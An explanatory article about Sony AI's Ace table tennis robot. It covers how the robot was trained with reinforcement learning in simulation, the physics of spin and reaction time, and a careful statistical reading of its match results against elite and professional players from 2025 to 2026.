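# Sony AI's Ace, the Robot That Beat Elite Table Tennis Players

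## What Ace is and why table tennis is hard for a robot

Ace is an autonomous robot built by Sony AI, Sony Group's artificial intelligence research division, to play competitive table tennis against people. Its single arm holds a racket and moves on two sliding and six rotating joints. According to Sony AI's *Ace Research Project*, nine cameras locate the ball and three event-based sensors (camera chips whose pixels report only changes in brightness) measure its spin. During rallies, a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, turns those measurements into commands for the arm. The network learned to do this in a computer simulation. In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals. By April 2026, it had beaten several professionals with current or recent world rankings.

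### From juggling to matches

Sony founded Sony AI in April 2020, and Ace was one of its first projects. Michael Spranger, now the division's president, recruited the engineer Peter Dürr to lead the work. Spranger says in Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) that there was no staff or office at the time. The robot began by juggling a ball. It moved on to cooperative rallies, in which a person and the robot try to keep the ball going, and then to matches against increasingly strong opponents.

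Matches are harder for a robot than rallies with a cooperative partner who hits balls it can reach, because an opponent looks for shots it can't reach and keeps hitting them. Guilherme Maeda, who leads the design of Ace's serves and the evaluation of its play, told Sony AI that new opponents sometimes revealed flaws that nobody had noticed. The arm's speed also made safety a concern, so early players wore helmets, pads and glasses. The team dropped some of that gear as safety certification came through.

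Sony AI had already used a similar training method for GT Sophy, a program that reached superhuman level in the racing video game Gran Turismo in 2022. GT Sophy could compete in the same simulation it had practised in, but Ace had to apply what it learned in simulation to a real table, with real rubber and air.

On 22 April 2026 the journal Nature published the team's study, *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, by Dürr, El Gheche, Maeda and colleagues, and put it on the cover. The study reports on the matches of April 2025. Before the 2026 matches, the engineers trained a larger network, improved the simulated physics, cut more than four kilograms from the robot's base and fitted stronger motors to two joints, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Because of these changes, a measurement from the Nature study may not hold for the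 robot that beat professionals a year later.

### Rules and scoring

Two players hit a hollow plastic ball, 40 millimetres across and weighing 2.7 grams, over a low net on a table 2.74 metres long. After the ball bounces on a player's half, that player must hit it back onto the opponent's half before it bounces again, or lose the point.

Each point starts with a serve. The server tosses the ball at least 16 centimetres up from an open palm, without spin, and hits it on the way down so that it bounces first on the server's own half and then on the receiver's. The serve passes to the other player every two points. A serve is the only stroke that doesn't respond to an incoming ball, so the server is free to choose its speed, spin and placement. A good serve can win the point directly, which is called a service ace. Ace has only one arm, so a cup on the robot holds the ball and the same arm tosses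 and hits it.

Under international rules, the first player to reach 11 points wins the game, but at 10-10 play continues until one player leads by two points. The player who wins most of a fixed, odd number of games wins the match.

Japan's professional league, the T.League, scores most games differently. Under its collected regulations, *規約・規程集* (2021), whoever reaches 11 first wins in most regular-season games, even at 11-10, so a score of 10-10 leads to one deciding rally, a "golden point". The exceptions, which require a two-point lead, are the last possible game of a match, which starts at 6-6, and the single extra game that settles a tied team contest. The play-offs require a two-point lead in every game.

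Ace's 2026 matches certainly used the golden point, since Sony AI lists games that finished 11-10 and 10-11, which would be impossible if the winner needed a two-point lead. The evidence for the April 2025 matches is a little less direct. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), the official press summary of the study, says those matches followed the rules of the Japanese professional league, whose 2021 regulations included the golden point. Sony AI says they followed the rules of the International Table Tennis Federation (ITTF). Both can be true, because the league uses the international and Japanese rules except where its own regulations differ.

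The golden point makes luck matter slightly more in a close game. Suppose one player wins each rally with probability *p*. From 10-10 under the two-point rule, that player wins the next two rallies with probability *p*², loses both with probability (1 − *p*)², or splits them and starts again. The player's chance of winning the game is therefore *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). If *p* is 55%, that chance is about 60%, compared with 55% under a golden point.

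Short matches also help the weaker player. Tournaments typically use the best of five or seven games, while Ace's 2026 matches against professionals were best of three. A player who wins 60% of games will win about 65% of best-of-three matches and about 71% of best-of-seven matches. Neither effect is large, but both make an upset more likely, so a single upset is weaker evidence than a run of wins.

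### Elite and professional players

In the tests of Ace, "elite" and "professional" refer to different groups of players. The five elite players of April 2025 each had more than ten years of active experience and trained for 20 hours a week on average, according to Nature Asia. Science Japan's *AI robot developed by "Sony AI" defeats table tennis players* (2026) adds that they had played in national tournaments. They would beat almost anyone at a local club, but they do not play in a professional league, unlike the two professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone.

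For the 2026 matches, Sony AI counted anyone with a current or recent world ranking as a professional. The career-best rankings of Ace's professional opponents ranged from 5th to 296th, and some of these players were no longer ranked by April 2026, so "beat a professional" can describe quite different achievements.

### Spin

A table tennis ball is hard to return because of both its speed and its spin. Players create spin by brushing the ball with the racket's grippy rubber surface as they hit it, and the spin changes how the ball flies, bounces and comes off the next racket.

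With topspin, the top of the ball turns in the direction of flight. The spinning surface deflects the surrounding air upwards, and the air pushes the ball down (the Magnus effect). A player can therefore hit the ball hard and still have it dip onto the table. The ball tends to jump upwards off the opponent's racket, so the opponent has to tilt the racket face down to keep the return from going past the end of the table.

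Backspin is the reverse. It makes the ball float, and the opponent's return tends to drop into the net unless they lift the ball. Sidespin, common in serves, curves the ball left or right.

A "knuckle" ball has little or no spin. It would be easy to return if the opponent knew it was coming, but a player can disguise it with a stroke that looks as if it produces spin. An opponent who lifts the ball to counter expected backspin then sends it too high or off the end of the table, while one who tilts the racket down to counter expected topspin hits it into the net.

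Figures for spin come in several units. One revolution is 2π radians, or about 6.28. The spin that Sony AI gives as typical of the sport's extremes, over 160 revolutions per second, is thus about 1,000 radians per second. The figure of 450 radians per second, up to which Ace consistently returned more than three quarters of balls, is about 72 revolutions per second. (Sony AI also uses revolutions per minute for the sensors, and 9,000 of those make 150 per second.)

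A table tennis ball has a radius of two centimetres, so when it spins at 1,000 radians per second, its surface moves at 20 metres per second relative to its centre. That is as fast as the whole ball travels in a hard shot. Few real shots combine that speed and that spin, but if one did so with topspin, the underside would move backwards relative to the centre, the two speeds would cancel at the bounce, and the ball would hardly rub against the table. With backspin, the speeds would add up, the ball would scrape the table at 40 metres per second, and friction would slow it sharply. So two balls can arrive at the same place with the same speed and leave the table quite differently. A robot that knows only the ball's position has to infer the spin from the curve of the flight, and much of the flight is over before the curve is clear.

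### How little time there is

Sony AI says the fastest balls travel at more than 20 metres per second. At 20 metres per second, ignoring air drag, a ball covers the table's 2.74-metre length in about 0.14 seconds.

Sony AI puts the reaction time of elite human players at roughly 230 milliseconds. In that time the ball would travel 4.6 metres, well past the end of the table. If both players stand a metre behind their ends, the ball has 4.74 metres to go and takes 237 milliseconds, which leaves the receiver 7 milliseconds to swing. Drag slows such a light ball noticeably, so the real times are longer. Even so, nobody can play by waiting to see the ball before responding, so good players watch the opponent's body and racket, guess what is coming, and start to move before the ball is on its way.

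Ace has much less need to guess. Its end-to-end latency, the delay between sensing and moving in response, is 20.2 milliseconds, and perception takes up about half of that. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels about 0.4 metres during the full delay. The ball spends 137 milliseconds above the table, which would leave Ace about 117 milliseconds to move its arm. Ace can also keep correcting its swing as it gets new measurements of the ball.

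Ace's shorter latency is a big advantage, but the ratio of eleven to one exaggerates it because a person who anticipates well begins to respond long before 230 milliseconds have passed. Latency is also only the delay before a response starts, so a robot that responds within 20 milliseconds still loses the point if its arm doesn't get the racket to the right place at the right speed and angle.

### Why Ace learned instead of following instructions

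Sony AI had Ace learn its rally strokes from experience. The right stroke depends on the ball's speed, spin and placement and on the position of the robot's arm. There are too many combinations of these for programmers to specify where to move the racket and how to angle it in each case.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. It does this by adjusting its policy, which for Ace is the neural network that turns sensor data into movement commands. In the textbook version, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one moment and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count a little less. Because the sum includes later rewards, the program can learn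 to prepare. For example, moving the arm early earns nothing at that moment, but it makes the reward for a good return more likely.

Trial and error takes an enormous number of trials, and most of the early ones go badly. A real arm would be slow at this and would probably break, so Sony AI trained the policy in a simulation, a program that calculates how the ball flies and bounces and how the arm moves. But the policy also learns any errors in the simulator's physics. If simulated balls dip slightly too early, the policy will learn to hit balls that dip too early. Simulation-to-real transfer means running the policy on the physical robot without retraining it there, and how well it works depends on how small these errors are.

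Sony AI calls its method "model-free" because the policy learned directly which commands tend to work, and it doesn't use equations to predict the result of each possible stroke before choosing one. The term describes the learning, not the simulator, which contains many physical models. The team used reinforcement learning only for rallies and found the serves with automated search methods.

### What would show that Ace is an expert

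In its announcement of the Nature study, Sony AI (2026) called Ace the first robot to play a popular physical sport as well as human experts do. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, divides play into skill (moving the joints to produce a shot), tactics (choosing placement and pace within a rally) and strategy (planning over a whole match). He told Sony AI that the study concentrates on skill, that tactics and strategy have room to improve, and that some people are still better than Ace. The strength of Sony AI's claim depends on which of these abilities an expert needs, since a robot could be expert in skill but quite ordinary in tactics and strategy.

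Match results are the most direct evidence, because a match tests all of this at once against someone who is trying to win. Umpires licensed by the Japan Table Tennis Association officiated in April 2025, so there is little reason to doubt the scoring, but the sample is small, with seven matches against seven people. Results also don't show how a robot wins. It might win with one unusual serve that an opponent would learn to read over repeated matches, or because people are unsettled by an opponent with no face or body to watch. Records of individual shots and the players' accounts provide some evidence about this.

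Engineering measurements such as latency and tracking accuracy can explain why Ace wins, but they can't establish that it plays well, because a robot with excellent cameras and a poor policy would lose. Comparisons of simulated and real play show how well the learned skill transfers to a physical table, including on shots that the simulator models badly. To check Sony AI's claim of a "first", we need to know what other table tennis robots have done, against whom and with what equipment. Whether the result is a landmark for robotics is a matter of judgement, and the views of roboticists outside Sony carry the most weight.

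## Results of the matches from April 2025 to April 2026

Sony AI has published results from three rounds of matches, held in April 2025, December 2025, and February to April 2026. Ace's record against professionals improved with each round, but the opponents, the match format and the robot all changed, so a single win rate for the whole year would mean little.

### April 2025

Sony held the matches in the Nature study on an Olympic-sized court it built for them at its Tokyo headquarters, according to O'Brien (2026) in *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*. The table, the ball and the serves had to meet official regulations, and SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* adds that two umpires officiated each match. Michael Spranger told O'Brien that the team wanted the robot's speed and reach to be comparable to a skilled athlete's. He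 said it would be easy to build a machine that shot the ball back faster than anyone could return it, but that such a machine would win without really playing the game.

Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* lists five elite players in this round: Akito Saeki, Riki Abe, Mizuki Akagawa, Miyu Sasaki and Miyuki Igarashi. SlashGear reports that the elite players had competed in regional or national championships in Japan, while Science Japan reports that they had national-tournament experience. The two professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, had never faced Ace before.

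Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players, taking seven of the 13 games. In its two losses to the professionals, it won one of seven games.

These totals reveal most of the match scores. Ace and the elite players played 13 games in five matches. Five best-of-five matches would take at least 15, so these must have been shorter, presumably best of three. Ace won six of its seven games in the three matches it won, and the seventh in a match it lost. The elite players won four of their six games in their two match wins, and the other two in matches that Ace won. Ace therefore won one match 2–0 and two 2–1, and lost one 1–2 and one 0–2. Three of the five matches went to a deciding game, and Ace won two of them. If it had lost both, it would have won only one of the five matches.

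The matches against Ando and Sone were best of five, according to Inquirer Plus. Ace won only one of the seven games played, so it must have lost one match 0–3 and the other 1–3. Nature Asia doesn't name the professional who lost a game to Ace.

Some accounts mix up games and matches. heise's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* credits Ace with winning one of seven matches against professionals, but Ace won one of seven games over two matches. Sony AI itself wrote in June 2026 that Ace won its "first game against a professional player" in December 2025. Ace had already won a game against a professional in April 2025, so the December win must have been its first match win against one.

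### December 2025

Sony AI reported that Ace played four new players in December 2025, two elite and two professional, and beat both elite players and one of the professionals. Sony AI didn't name the winners or give any scores in its release.

The two professionals were Mayuka Taira, who reached the women's singles final of the US Open in 2019, and Kazuhiro Yoshimura. Dunham reported for Reuters that Taira lost a match to Ace in December 2025. If Ace beat one professional and lost to the other, Yoshimura must have beaten it, though neither Sony AI nor the news reports say so directly.

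The number of opponents is also unclear. Sony AI's player profiles list six people in the December tournament: Taira, Yoshimura and the elite players Honoka Nozaki, Haruki Maehara, Rui Takenaka and Akito Saeki. A photograph in Gizmodo's *Watch Sony’s AI Robot Compete With—and Beat—Elite Table Tennis Players* shows a seventh, the coach Yamato Kawamata, playing Ace that month.

"New" most likely meant new to Ace. According to the profiles, exactly two professionals (Taira and Yoshimura) and two elite players (Nozaki and Maehara) first played the robot in December. Saeki had played it in April, Takenaka had also played it before, and Kawamata had been playing it since late 2023.

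If this is right, the result of three wins against four players leaves out everyone who already knew the robot. Their matches would have been especially informative. Saeki played in both tournaments, so comparing his two results would have shown how a changed robot did against the same person. Dunham reports that Takenaka has both won and lost matches against Ace, but doesn't give dates. The full December record could be better or worse than the published one.

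### February to April 2026

In the third round, Sony AI aimed to beat professionals with a current or recent world ranking. Eight of them played Ace, all for the first time, and one, Shiomi, returned for a second session three weeks later. Each session had two to four best-of-three matches, so Sony AI's win rates are based on very few matches. The match counts in this table are calculated from Sony AI's list of game scores.

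| Player | Date in 2026 | Best world ranking | Ranking in April 2026 | Matches won and lost by Ace | Ace's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao* | 17 February | Women's 195 (2017) | None | 3–0 | 100% |
| Shiomi* | 26 February | Women's 32 (2018) | None | 3–1 | 75% |
| Ono* | 4 March | Men's 296 (2025) | 357 | 0–3 | 0% |
| Shiomi* | 18 March | Women's 32 (2018) | None | 2–0 | 100% |
| Okano* | 18 March | Men's 179 (2026) | 193 | 2–0 | 100% |
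| Miyuu Kihara | 25 March | Women's 13 (2022) | 26 | 3–0 | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | 25 March | Men's 99 (2017) | None | 1–2 | 33.3% |
| Igarashi | 25 March | Men's 211 (2026) | 223 | 1–1 | 50% |
| Miu Hirano | 21 April | Women's 5 (2017) | 31 | 2–0 | 100% |

\* Internal assessment without external umpires.

(This Igarashi is not Miyuki Igarashi, the elite player of April 2025.)

Ace beat seven of the eight players at least once. Hirano, who won silver medals with Japan's women's team at the Tokyo and Paris Olympics, lost all four games, 11–6, 11–3, 11–3 and 11–7. Kihara, who had the highest current ranking of anyone Ace had beaten, won one of seven games. Ono won all six games against Ace and never allowed it more than nine points in a game.

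Ace beat seven players whom Sony AI calls "ranked professionals". Three of them, Nagao, Shiomi and Ryuzaki, had reached their best rankings in 2017 or 2018 and had since dropped out of the rankings, though all three were still playing league table tennis in Japan. Hirano's world ranking of fifth also dates from 2017, so it is fairer to say that Ace beat the world's 31st-ranked woman, who had once been fifth.

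The main text of Sony AI's account says that licensed umpires officiated at every match, but a note to the results says that five of the nine sessions were internal assessments without external umpires. The note is more specific and is probably correct. In those sessions, Sony AI's staff or the players presumably had to settle any doubtful serve or edge ball.

Ace won 7 of 10 matches (70%) with external umpires and 10 of 14 (71%) without them, so the lack of external umpires doesn't seem to have inflated its results. The comparison is rough because the opponents differed, but Ace's worst defeat, against Ono, came in an internal session.

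Sony AI's first announcement of these results was more flattering. In its release of 22 April, Sony AI said that Ace had played three new professionals in March and defeated all of them "at least once". These were evidently the three who played on 25 March. Ace won five of eight matches that day, but three of those wins were against Kihara. Ryuzaki beat Ace in two of three matches, and Igarashi in one of two. The release left out Ono, who had beaten Ace three times earlier that month. To its credit, Sony AI published that result in June along with the other internal sessions.

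Beating a player "at least once" is an easy standard to meet when the robot gets several tries. If Ace had only a 40% chance of winning each match against a player, it would still win at least one of three matches about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). A stricter standard is winning more matches than it lost against a player. Ace met this standard against five of the eight players (Nagao, Shiomi, Okano, Kihara and Hirano). It won as many matches as it lost against Igarashi, and lost more than it won against Ryuzaki and Ono.

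### Women and men

Ace won 13 of 14 matches against the four women and 4 of 10 against the four men. In games, its record was 27–4 against the women and 10–12 against the men.

Women and men have separate world rankings, so Kihara's 26th place and Okano's 193rd can't be compared directly. But the women Ace beat ranked much higher among women than the men did among men. Ryuzaki was the only man who had ever been in the top 100, and he won two of three matches.

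The difference between the two groups is suggestive, but the groups are so small that it could be due to chance. Ace came out ahead against five of the eight players, including all four women. If those five had been picked at random, all four women would have been among them about 7% of the time (in four of the 56 possible combinations).

The men's results also varied widely. Okano and Ono both played for TT Saitama in the T.League. Okano won 13 of 57 points against Ace and lost every game. Ono, whose best ranking was more than 100 places lower, won 66 of 105 points and every game. Ono may have had a style that the robot handled poorly. The robot may also have improved in the two weeks between its match against Ono and its match against Okano on 18 March.

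Sony AI says that Ace can now beat professionals "consistently". Its results against women support this, but its results against men do not. Hirano's guess that Ace would rank around 50th among men also seems too high, since Ace lost three times to a man whose best ranking was 296th, although results against one opponent aren't enough to determine a ranking.

### How much the scores can establish

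The April 2025 result against elite players, three wins in five, gives only a vague idea of how good Ace was. Suppose it had some fixed probability *p* of beating a player of this kind. A 95% confidence interval contains the values of *p* for which the actual result would not be too surprising. At the lower end, three or more wins in five would happen only 2.5% of the time:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025

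The lower end of the range for Ace's chance of winning a match is about 15%. The upper end is about 95%, the chance at which three or fewer wins would happen only 2.5% of the time. So Ace might have been an underdog that would normally lose five matches in six, or a clear favourite that would rarely lose.

A robot that could beat elite players only one time in 20 would win three or more of five matches about once in 860 attempts. The April matches are therefore good evidence that Ace could compete with elite players, but not that it was better than them, since an equally good robot would win at least three of five half the time. Counting games instead of matches doesn't change this much. Ace won seven of 13 games, which gives an interval of about 25% to 81% for its chance of winning a game, and even that is too narrow if games against the same player tend to go the same way.

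The two defeats by professionals are weaker evidence still. With no wins in two matches, the interval for Ace's chance of winning runs from zero to about 84%. The matches alone also don't show that Ace did worse against professionals than against elite players. Four of its seven opponents beat it, and if those four had been picked at random, the chance that both professionals were among them would be 4/7 × 3/6, or about 29%. It is reasonable to believe the professionals were harder opponents, but mainly because professionals are usually better players.

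The 24 matches in the 2026 round involved only eight players, so the sample is smaller than the match count suggests. A player whose serve troubles Ace in one match will probably trouble it again an hour later, so Ono's three wins are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. If each player counts once, Ace came out ahead against five of the eight, and the confidence interval for that proportion runs from about 24% to 91%.

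Individual points are more useful for judging whether Ace outplayed a particular opponent on the day. Ace won 44 of 63 points against Hirano. If the two were equally good, Ace would do at least that well only about one time in a thousand, so luck is a poor explanation for that win. Against Igarashi, Ace won 48 points and lost 45, which is practically even.

Ace lost two of its three matches against Ryuzaki despite winning more points, 65 to 54, because the games it won were lopsided and most of the games it lost were close. Ace won 52% of the points against all four men combined, 48% if Okano is excluded, and 64% against the women.

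Guilherme Maeda told Sony AI that warm-up, fatigue and confidence can all affect the outcome of a match. Sony AI has published scores from only one session with each professional except Shiomi, so readers can't tell how much of a result was due to the player's form that day, even if the session included many points.

### First meetings

None of the eight professionals in 2026 had played Ace before. Players on the professional circuit can watch recordings of an opponent and learn from earlier meetings, but these players had to work out the robot's serves and habits during the match. Ace had trained on shots from the April 2025 matches and from internal assessments against professionals, though it may not have been trained for Hirano's game in particular.

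If this gave Ace an advantage, the advantage should have shrunk as a session went on. The scores allow a rough check, assuming Sony AI lists each player's matches in the order they were played. Ace won six of its eight opening matches (75%) and nine of the 14 later matches in those sessions (64%). The win rate fell as expected, but with so few matches the drop could easily be chance.

Ryuzaki's scores look the most like those of a player who was learning. He lost the opening match 11–3, 11–2, won the next in straight games, and won the third after losing its first game. Igarashi, by contrast, won the opening match on a golden point in the final game and lost the next. Kihara lost the first two matches and did not win a game until the third.

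Peter Dürr told Dunham that professional players are very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses, and that the team is still working on this part of Ace's play. A long series against one well-prepared player would test it much better than two or three matches in an afternoon. Sony AI probably already has some such results. According to its profiles, Sasaki has returned for multiple matches since April 2025 and Kawamata has been playing Ace for years. The published scores don't include those matches.

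### Sony's choice of opponents and court

Sony AI says its partner Victas, which makes table tennis equipment, recruited the players, helped set up the experiments and supplied "strategic insights". Sony AI didn't enter Ace in an open tournament, where a draw decides who plays whom, and it doesn't explain how it and Victas chose the professionals.

The choice of opponents could affect the results even if nobody meant to favour the robot. Ace's record depends heavily on whether it faces someone like Okano or Ono, and four more men like Ono would have made the 2026 results look very different. Still, Sony AI was willing to invite strong players such as Hirano and Kihara. A stronger test would have had an outside body, such as a national association, pick opponents at random from a ranking list.

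The number of matches also varied from session to session, and Sony AI doesn't say who decided when to stop. Stopping after a win, or playing on after a defeat, would raise the robot's win rate. Nothing in the scores suggests that anyone did this deliberately. Ryuzaki's session ended with two defeats in a row, and Ono's ended with three.

The venue also favours Ace, which depends on cameras around the court. Its opponents have to travel to it and play in an unfamiliar place, while Ace never has to adjust to new lighting. The professionals in 2026 also volunteered their time, and nothing suggests that prize money or ranking points were at stake. Some may have been less motivated than in a league match, though not wanting to lose to a robot in front of its makers could have been a strong incentive.

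### A robot that changed between rounds

The engineers kept improving Ace, so each round tested a different version. Peter Stone told Sony AI that the robot of April 2025 didn't yet hit as hard or with as much spin as people, but that by December it did. The engineers upgraded it further before the 2026 matches, so we can learn little about the version that beat Hirano from the earlier losses to Ando and Sone, or about the April 2025 version from the win over Hirano.

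The scores support the view that Ace improved. In 2026 it won 37 of 53 games against professionals, or 70%. If it had been that good against Ando and Sone, it would have had only about a 0.4% chance of losing both matches and winning no more than one game. This assumes that Ando and Sone were no harder to beat than the average opponent of 2026. If they were as hard to beat as the four men, against whom Ace won 45% of games, the chance rises to about 10%, and bad luck in April becomes a more plausible explanation.

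The switch from best-of-five to best-of-three matches explains little of the improvement. A robot that wins 40% of games against a professional would win about 35% of best-of-three matches, compared with about 32% of best-of-five matches.

None of the four professionals from 2025 appears in the 2026 results. Shiomi is the only professional with published scores from two dates. On 26 February Ace won three of four matches against her and 59% of the points. On 18 March it won both matches and 66% of the points, although the first game ended 11–10. Sony AI says it used shots from internal assessments to train Ace but doesn't say which ones, so the robot may have had new training before the March matches. Shiomi had already played four matches against Ace in February, but she did no better in March.

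## What the shot data show about how Ace plays

Ace's cameras and sensors track the ball throughout a match, so Sony AI can measure the speed and spin of each side's shots. It has published a few summary figures from April 2025 and a comparison with 2026.

### Returning spin

Ace's return rate, the share of incoming balls it plays back legally, was "consistently" above 75% for spins of up to 450 radians per second, according to Sony AI. The word "consistently" suggests that the rate stayed above 75% at each level of spin in that range, which would make 75% the low point and the average higher.

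That limit is about 45% of the 1,000 radians per second that Sony AI gives as the sport's extreme. Science Japan mentions the return rate without the limit, which makes the result sound more general than it is. The sensors probably weren't the reason for the limit, since they can measure spin of more than 9,000 revolutions per minute, or about 940 radians per second. Ace may have missed more of the balls with heavier spin, which would be a weakness that opponents could exploit. Or the players may have hit too few of them to give a reliable rate, which would leave Ace's ability against heavy spin unknown.

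A return rate of 75% may sound low for a robot that beat elite players, but it has to be compared with the opponent's rate. Suppose that every serve is good, that Ace returns each ball with probability *a*, and that its opponent does so with probability *b*. If they serve equally often, Ace's share of the points is:

(1 − *b*)(1 + *a*) / (2(1 − *ab*))

When *a* and *b* are equal, this comes to one half, whether both players return 50% of balls or 95%. A small difference in return rates has a larger effect over a whole game. If Ace returns 80% of balls and its opponent 75%, Ace wins about 56% of points and therefore about 72% of games to 11 with a golden point.

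Real rallies are less uniform than this. A return counts as a success even if it floats up and gives the opponent an easy smash, which makes the next ball much harder to reach. Two players with the same return rate can therefore differ a lot in how hard their returns are to play against.

### Service aces

Ace won 16 points directly from its serves against the elite players, who together won eight from theirs, according to Sony AI. If each of those 24 points had been equally likely to go to either side, Ace would have won 16 or more about 8% of the time. Its serves were probably harder to return than the players', but luck could explain the difference.

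In the 13 games against elite players, Ace won a point directly with an estimated one in seven of its serves, and the players did so with about one in 14. The games probably had about 220 points in total, with about 110 serves for each side, if they were as long as Ace's games against men in 2026, which averaged 17 points.

The matches were close enough that eight extra points over 13 games could matter. If Ace and the elite players had split all the other points evenly, Ace would have won about 52% of points overall, and a player who wins 52% of points wins about 57% of games. Ace won seven of 13 games, or 54%. So its serves alone could account for its narrow lead, and it may have been no better than the elite players once a rally was under way.

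Ace's serves came from an automated search, separate from the reinforcement-learning network that plays the rallies. A point won directly by a serve therefore shows that the search found a good serve and that the arm could perform it, but provides no evidence about the network.

Opponents' unfamiliarity with Ace may also have helped it. Three of the five elite players (Riki Abe, Miyu Sasaki and Miyuki Igarashi) first met the robot at that tournament, according to Sony AI's player profiles. If most of the 16 service aces came in opening games, Ace's advantage might not last against a regular opponent, but Sony AI's total doesn't separate early games from late ones.

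### How hard Ace hits

In April 2025, Ace hit the ball more slowly than its strongest opponents did. Science Japan, a news service of the Japan Science and Technology Agency, reports that Ace's fastest shot travelled at 16.4 metres per second, while the fastest human shot Ace returned travelled at 19.6 metres per second.

On its project page, Sony AI says the hardware lets Ace "return balls at linear velocities of up to 19.6m/s", which could refer to the ball's speed as it arrives or as it leaves Ace's racket. Science Japan makes clear that it is the arriving speed, so Ace could handle shots about 20% faster than any it produced.

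Ignoring air drag, a ball at 16.4 metres per second crosses the length of the table in 167 milliseconds, and one at 19.6 takes 140. The extra 27 milliseconds helps a player, but the slower shot is still not easy to return.

Both numbers are extremes, so they are a poor guide to a typical rally. The human figure also covers only shots that Ace returned, so the players may have hit faster ones that got past it.

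Still, the speeds make it unlikely that Ace beat elite players through sheer power, which Michael Spranger's team had set out to avoid.

### Hitting early after the bounce

Ace tends to hit the ball sooner after it bounces than people do. Peter Dürr told Sony AI that this habit "just emerged" from training and that the team doesn't particularly like it. Ace hits early even when it would do better to move back from the table first.

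A player who backs away from the table gets more time and room for a long swing. Always taking the ball early means giving up some of the shots that such a swing allows, and Dürr thinks the habit may narrow Ace's range. He expects Ace's timing to become more human as the program explores more options in training.

But early hitting also puts pressure on the opponent. Suppose the ball travels at 10 metres per second in both directions. If Ace meets it one metre sooner, the ball travels one metre less each way, and the opponent has 0.2 seconds less between hitting one shot and receiving the next. That is nearly as long as an elite player's reaction time of 0.23 seconds. Ace can therefore rush an opponent without hitting especially hard, so ball speed understates how fast it plays.

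Human players learn their timing partly from coaches and other players. Jacobs writes in *Sony AI builds a table tennis robot that reacts faster than humans* that Ace's timing and choice of shots are unusual because it developed its own responses in simulation instead of copying people. Dürr said this can make rallies unpredictable.

Sony AI doesn't explain why training favoured early hits. One possible reason is that the ball has less time to stray from its predicted path. Another is that reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards slightly less, so a good return is worth a little more if it comes sooner.

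Before the 2026 matches, the engineers added a reward for being in a good position to manoeuvre when Ace hit the ball, according to Sony AI. The reward was larger when more time passed between the bounce and the hit, and smaller when the robot's base moved further during that time. It was meant to make Ace get into position early, but it should also have discouraged very early hits.

Sony AI hasn't reported whether Ace now hits later, but Miu Hirano noticed that it moves quickly, stops and then hits, which is what the new reward encourages.

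### Consistency or power

Ace may win by returning the ball until its opponent makes a mistake. Hirano told Sony AI that Ace makes no mistakes in a steady rally, but she was describing the 2026 robot, and a steady rally is easier to handle than the attacking shots players use to win points.

SlashGear reports that in the April 2025 shot data, the human players' winning shots tended to be stronger than their average shots, while Ace's winning shots differed little from its average ones. The humans scored mostly with fast topspin, but Ace scored in several ways. Nature Asia likewise says that Ace won points with varied spin, not simply with faster shots.

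To check such a pattern, researchers can compare the average speed of a player's winning shots with that of the player's other shots. They then calculate a *p*-value, the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the two groups really had the same average speed. A very small *p*-value is good evidence that the player hits winners harder. A large one means chance could easily explain the difference, but it doesn't prove the speeds are equal. With only a few dozen winning shots, a test could miss a real difference.

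Comparing the two averages can only show whether a player wins points by hitting harder than usual. Matching averages wouldn't show that Ace lacks power, because a player who hits every ball as hard as possible would also have winners no faster than the rest. The top speeds are better evidence on power, and they suggest that Ace hit less hard than its opponents in April 2025.

Ace's shot selection may explain the result better than its consistency does. People often wait for a weak ball before attacking, so their fast shots come when they are already likely to win the point. Ace draws its next type of shot from a set of learned skills, which Sony AI says makes it hard for opponents to predict. If the draw depends little on how good the opportunity is, Ace will hit some hard shots at poor moments and some gentle ones at good moments, and its winners will look much like its other shots. This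 would be a tactical weakness, and Peter Stone says Ace can still improve its tactics.

Rally length can be a misleading measure of consistency. In the earlier model, if Ace returns 85% of balls and its opponent returns 75%, the average rally lasts about five shots, counting the serve but not the final miss, and Ace wins 64% of the points. Swapping the two rates leaves the average length unchanged but reduces Ace's share of the points to 36%. Long rallies could mean that Ace rarely misses, or that its shots are easy to return.

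The data from April 2025 give fairly good evidence that Ace didn't win by hitting harder than people, but weaker evidence that it won by being more consistent. Its 16 service aces and varied winning shots show that it didn't only wait for mistakes. A count of each side's unforced errors would be a much better test of whether consistency explains its wins.

### More speed and spin in 2026

Sony AI says that in matches in December 2025 and March 2026, soon after the study, Ace hit faster shots, placed the ball closer to the edges of the table and played faster rallies than before. Shots near an edge make the opponent move further but leave less room for error, so Ace has to be accurate to keep winning with them.

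In June 2026, Sony AI published a comparison of ball speed and spin in the April 2025 matches and the 2026 matches against professionals. Ace hit the ball faster and with more spin in 2026. Its shots were about as fast as the professionals', but it couldn't match their highest spin.

In 2026, Ace won 70% of its games against the professionals while hitting about as hard as they did, so "consistency, not power" describes it less well than it did in 2025. Sony AI says the newer robot also returns the ball more consistently. Both the harder hitting and the better consistency may have helped, but it's impossible to tell from the scores how much each contributed.

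The professionals of 2026 hit the ball about as fast as the players of April 2025, but with much more spin. Since five of the seven earlier players were elite rather than professional, this suggests that heavy spin distinguishes professionals more than speed does. Sony AI draws a similar conclusion and thinks Ace could improve further by producing more spin.

It also means the return rate from April 2025 is a poor guide to the later matches. The professionals of 2026 probably hit more balls above 450 radians per second, and Ace still beat most of them, so the newer robot must have either returned heavy spin reasonably well or won enough other points to make up for it. An updated return rate for each level of spin would show which.

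Sony AI credits stronger motors and a lighter base for much of Ace's extra spin. An arm that accelerates faster can move the racket faster as it brushes the ball. Professionals who put more spin on the ball may also have given Ace more spin to send back. When a player slices under a topspin ball, the ball can keep turning the same way as it flies back, which makes it backspin.

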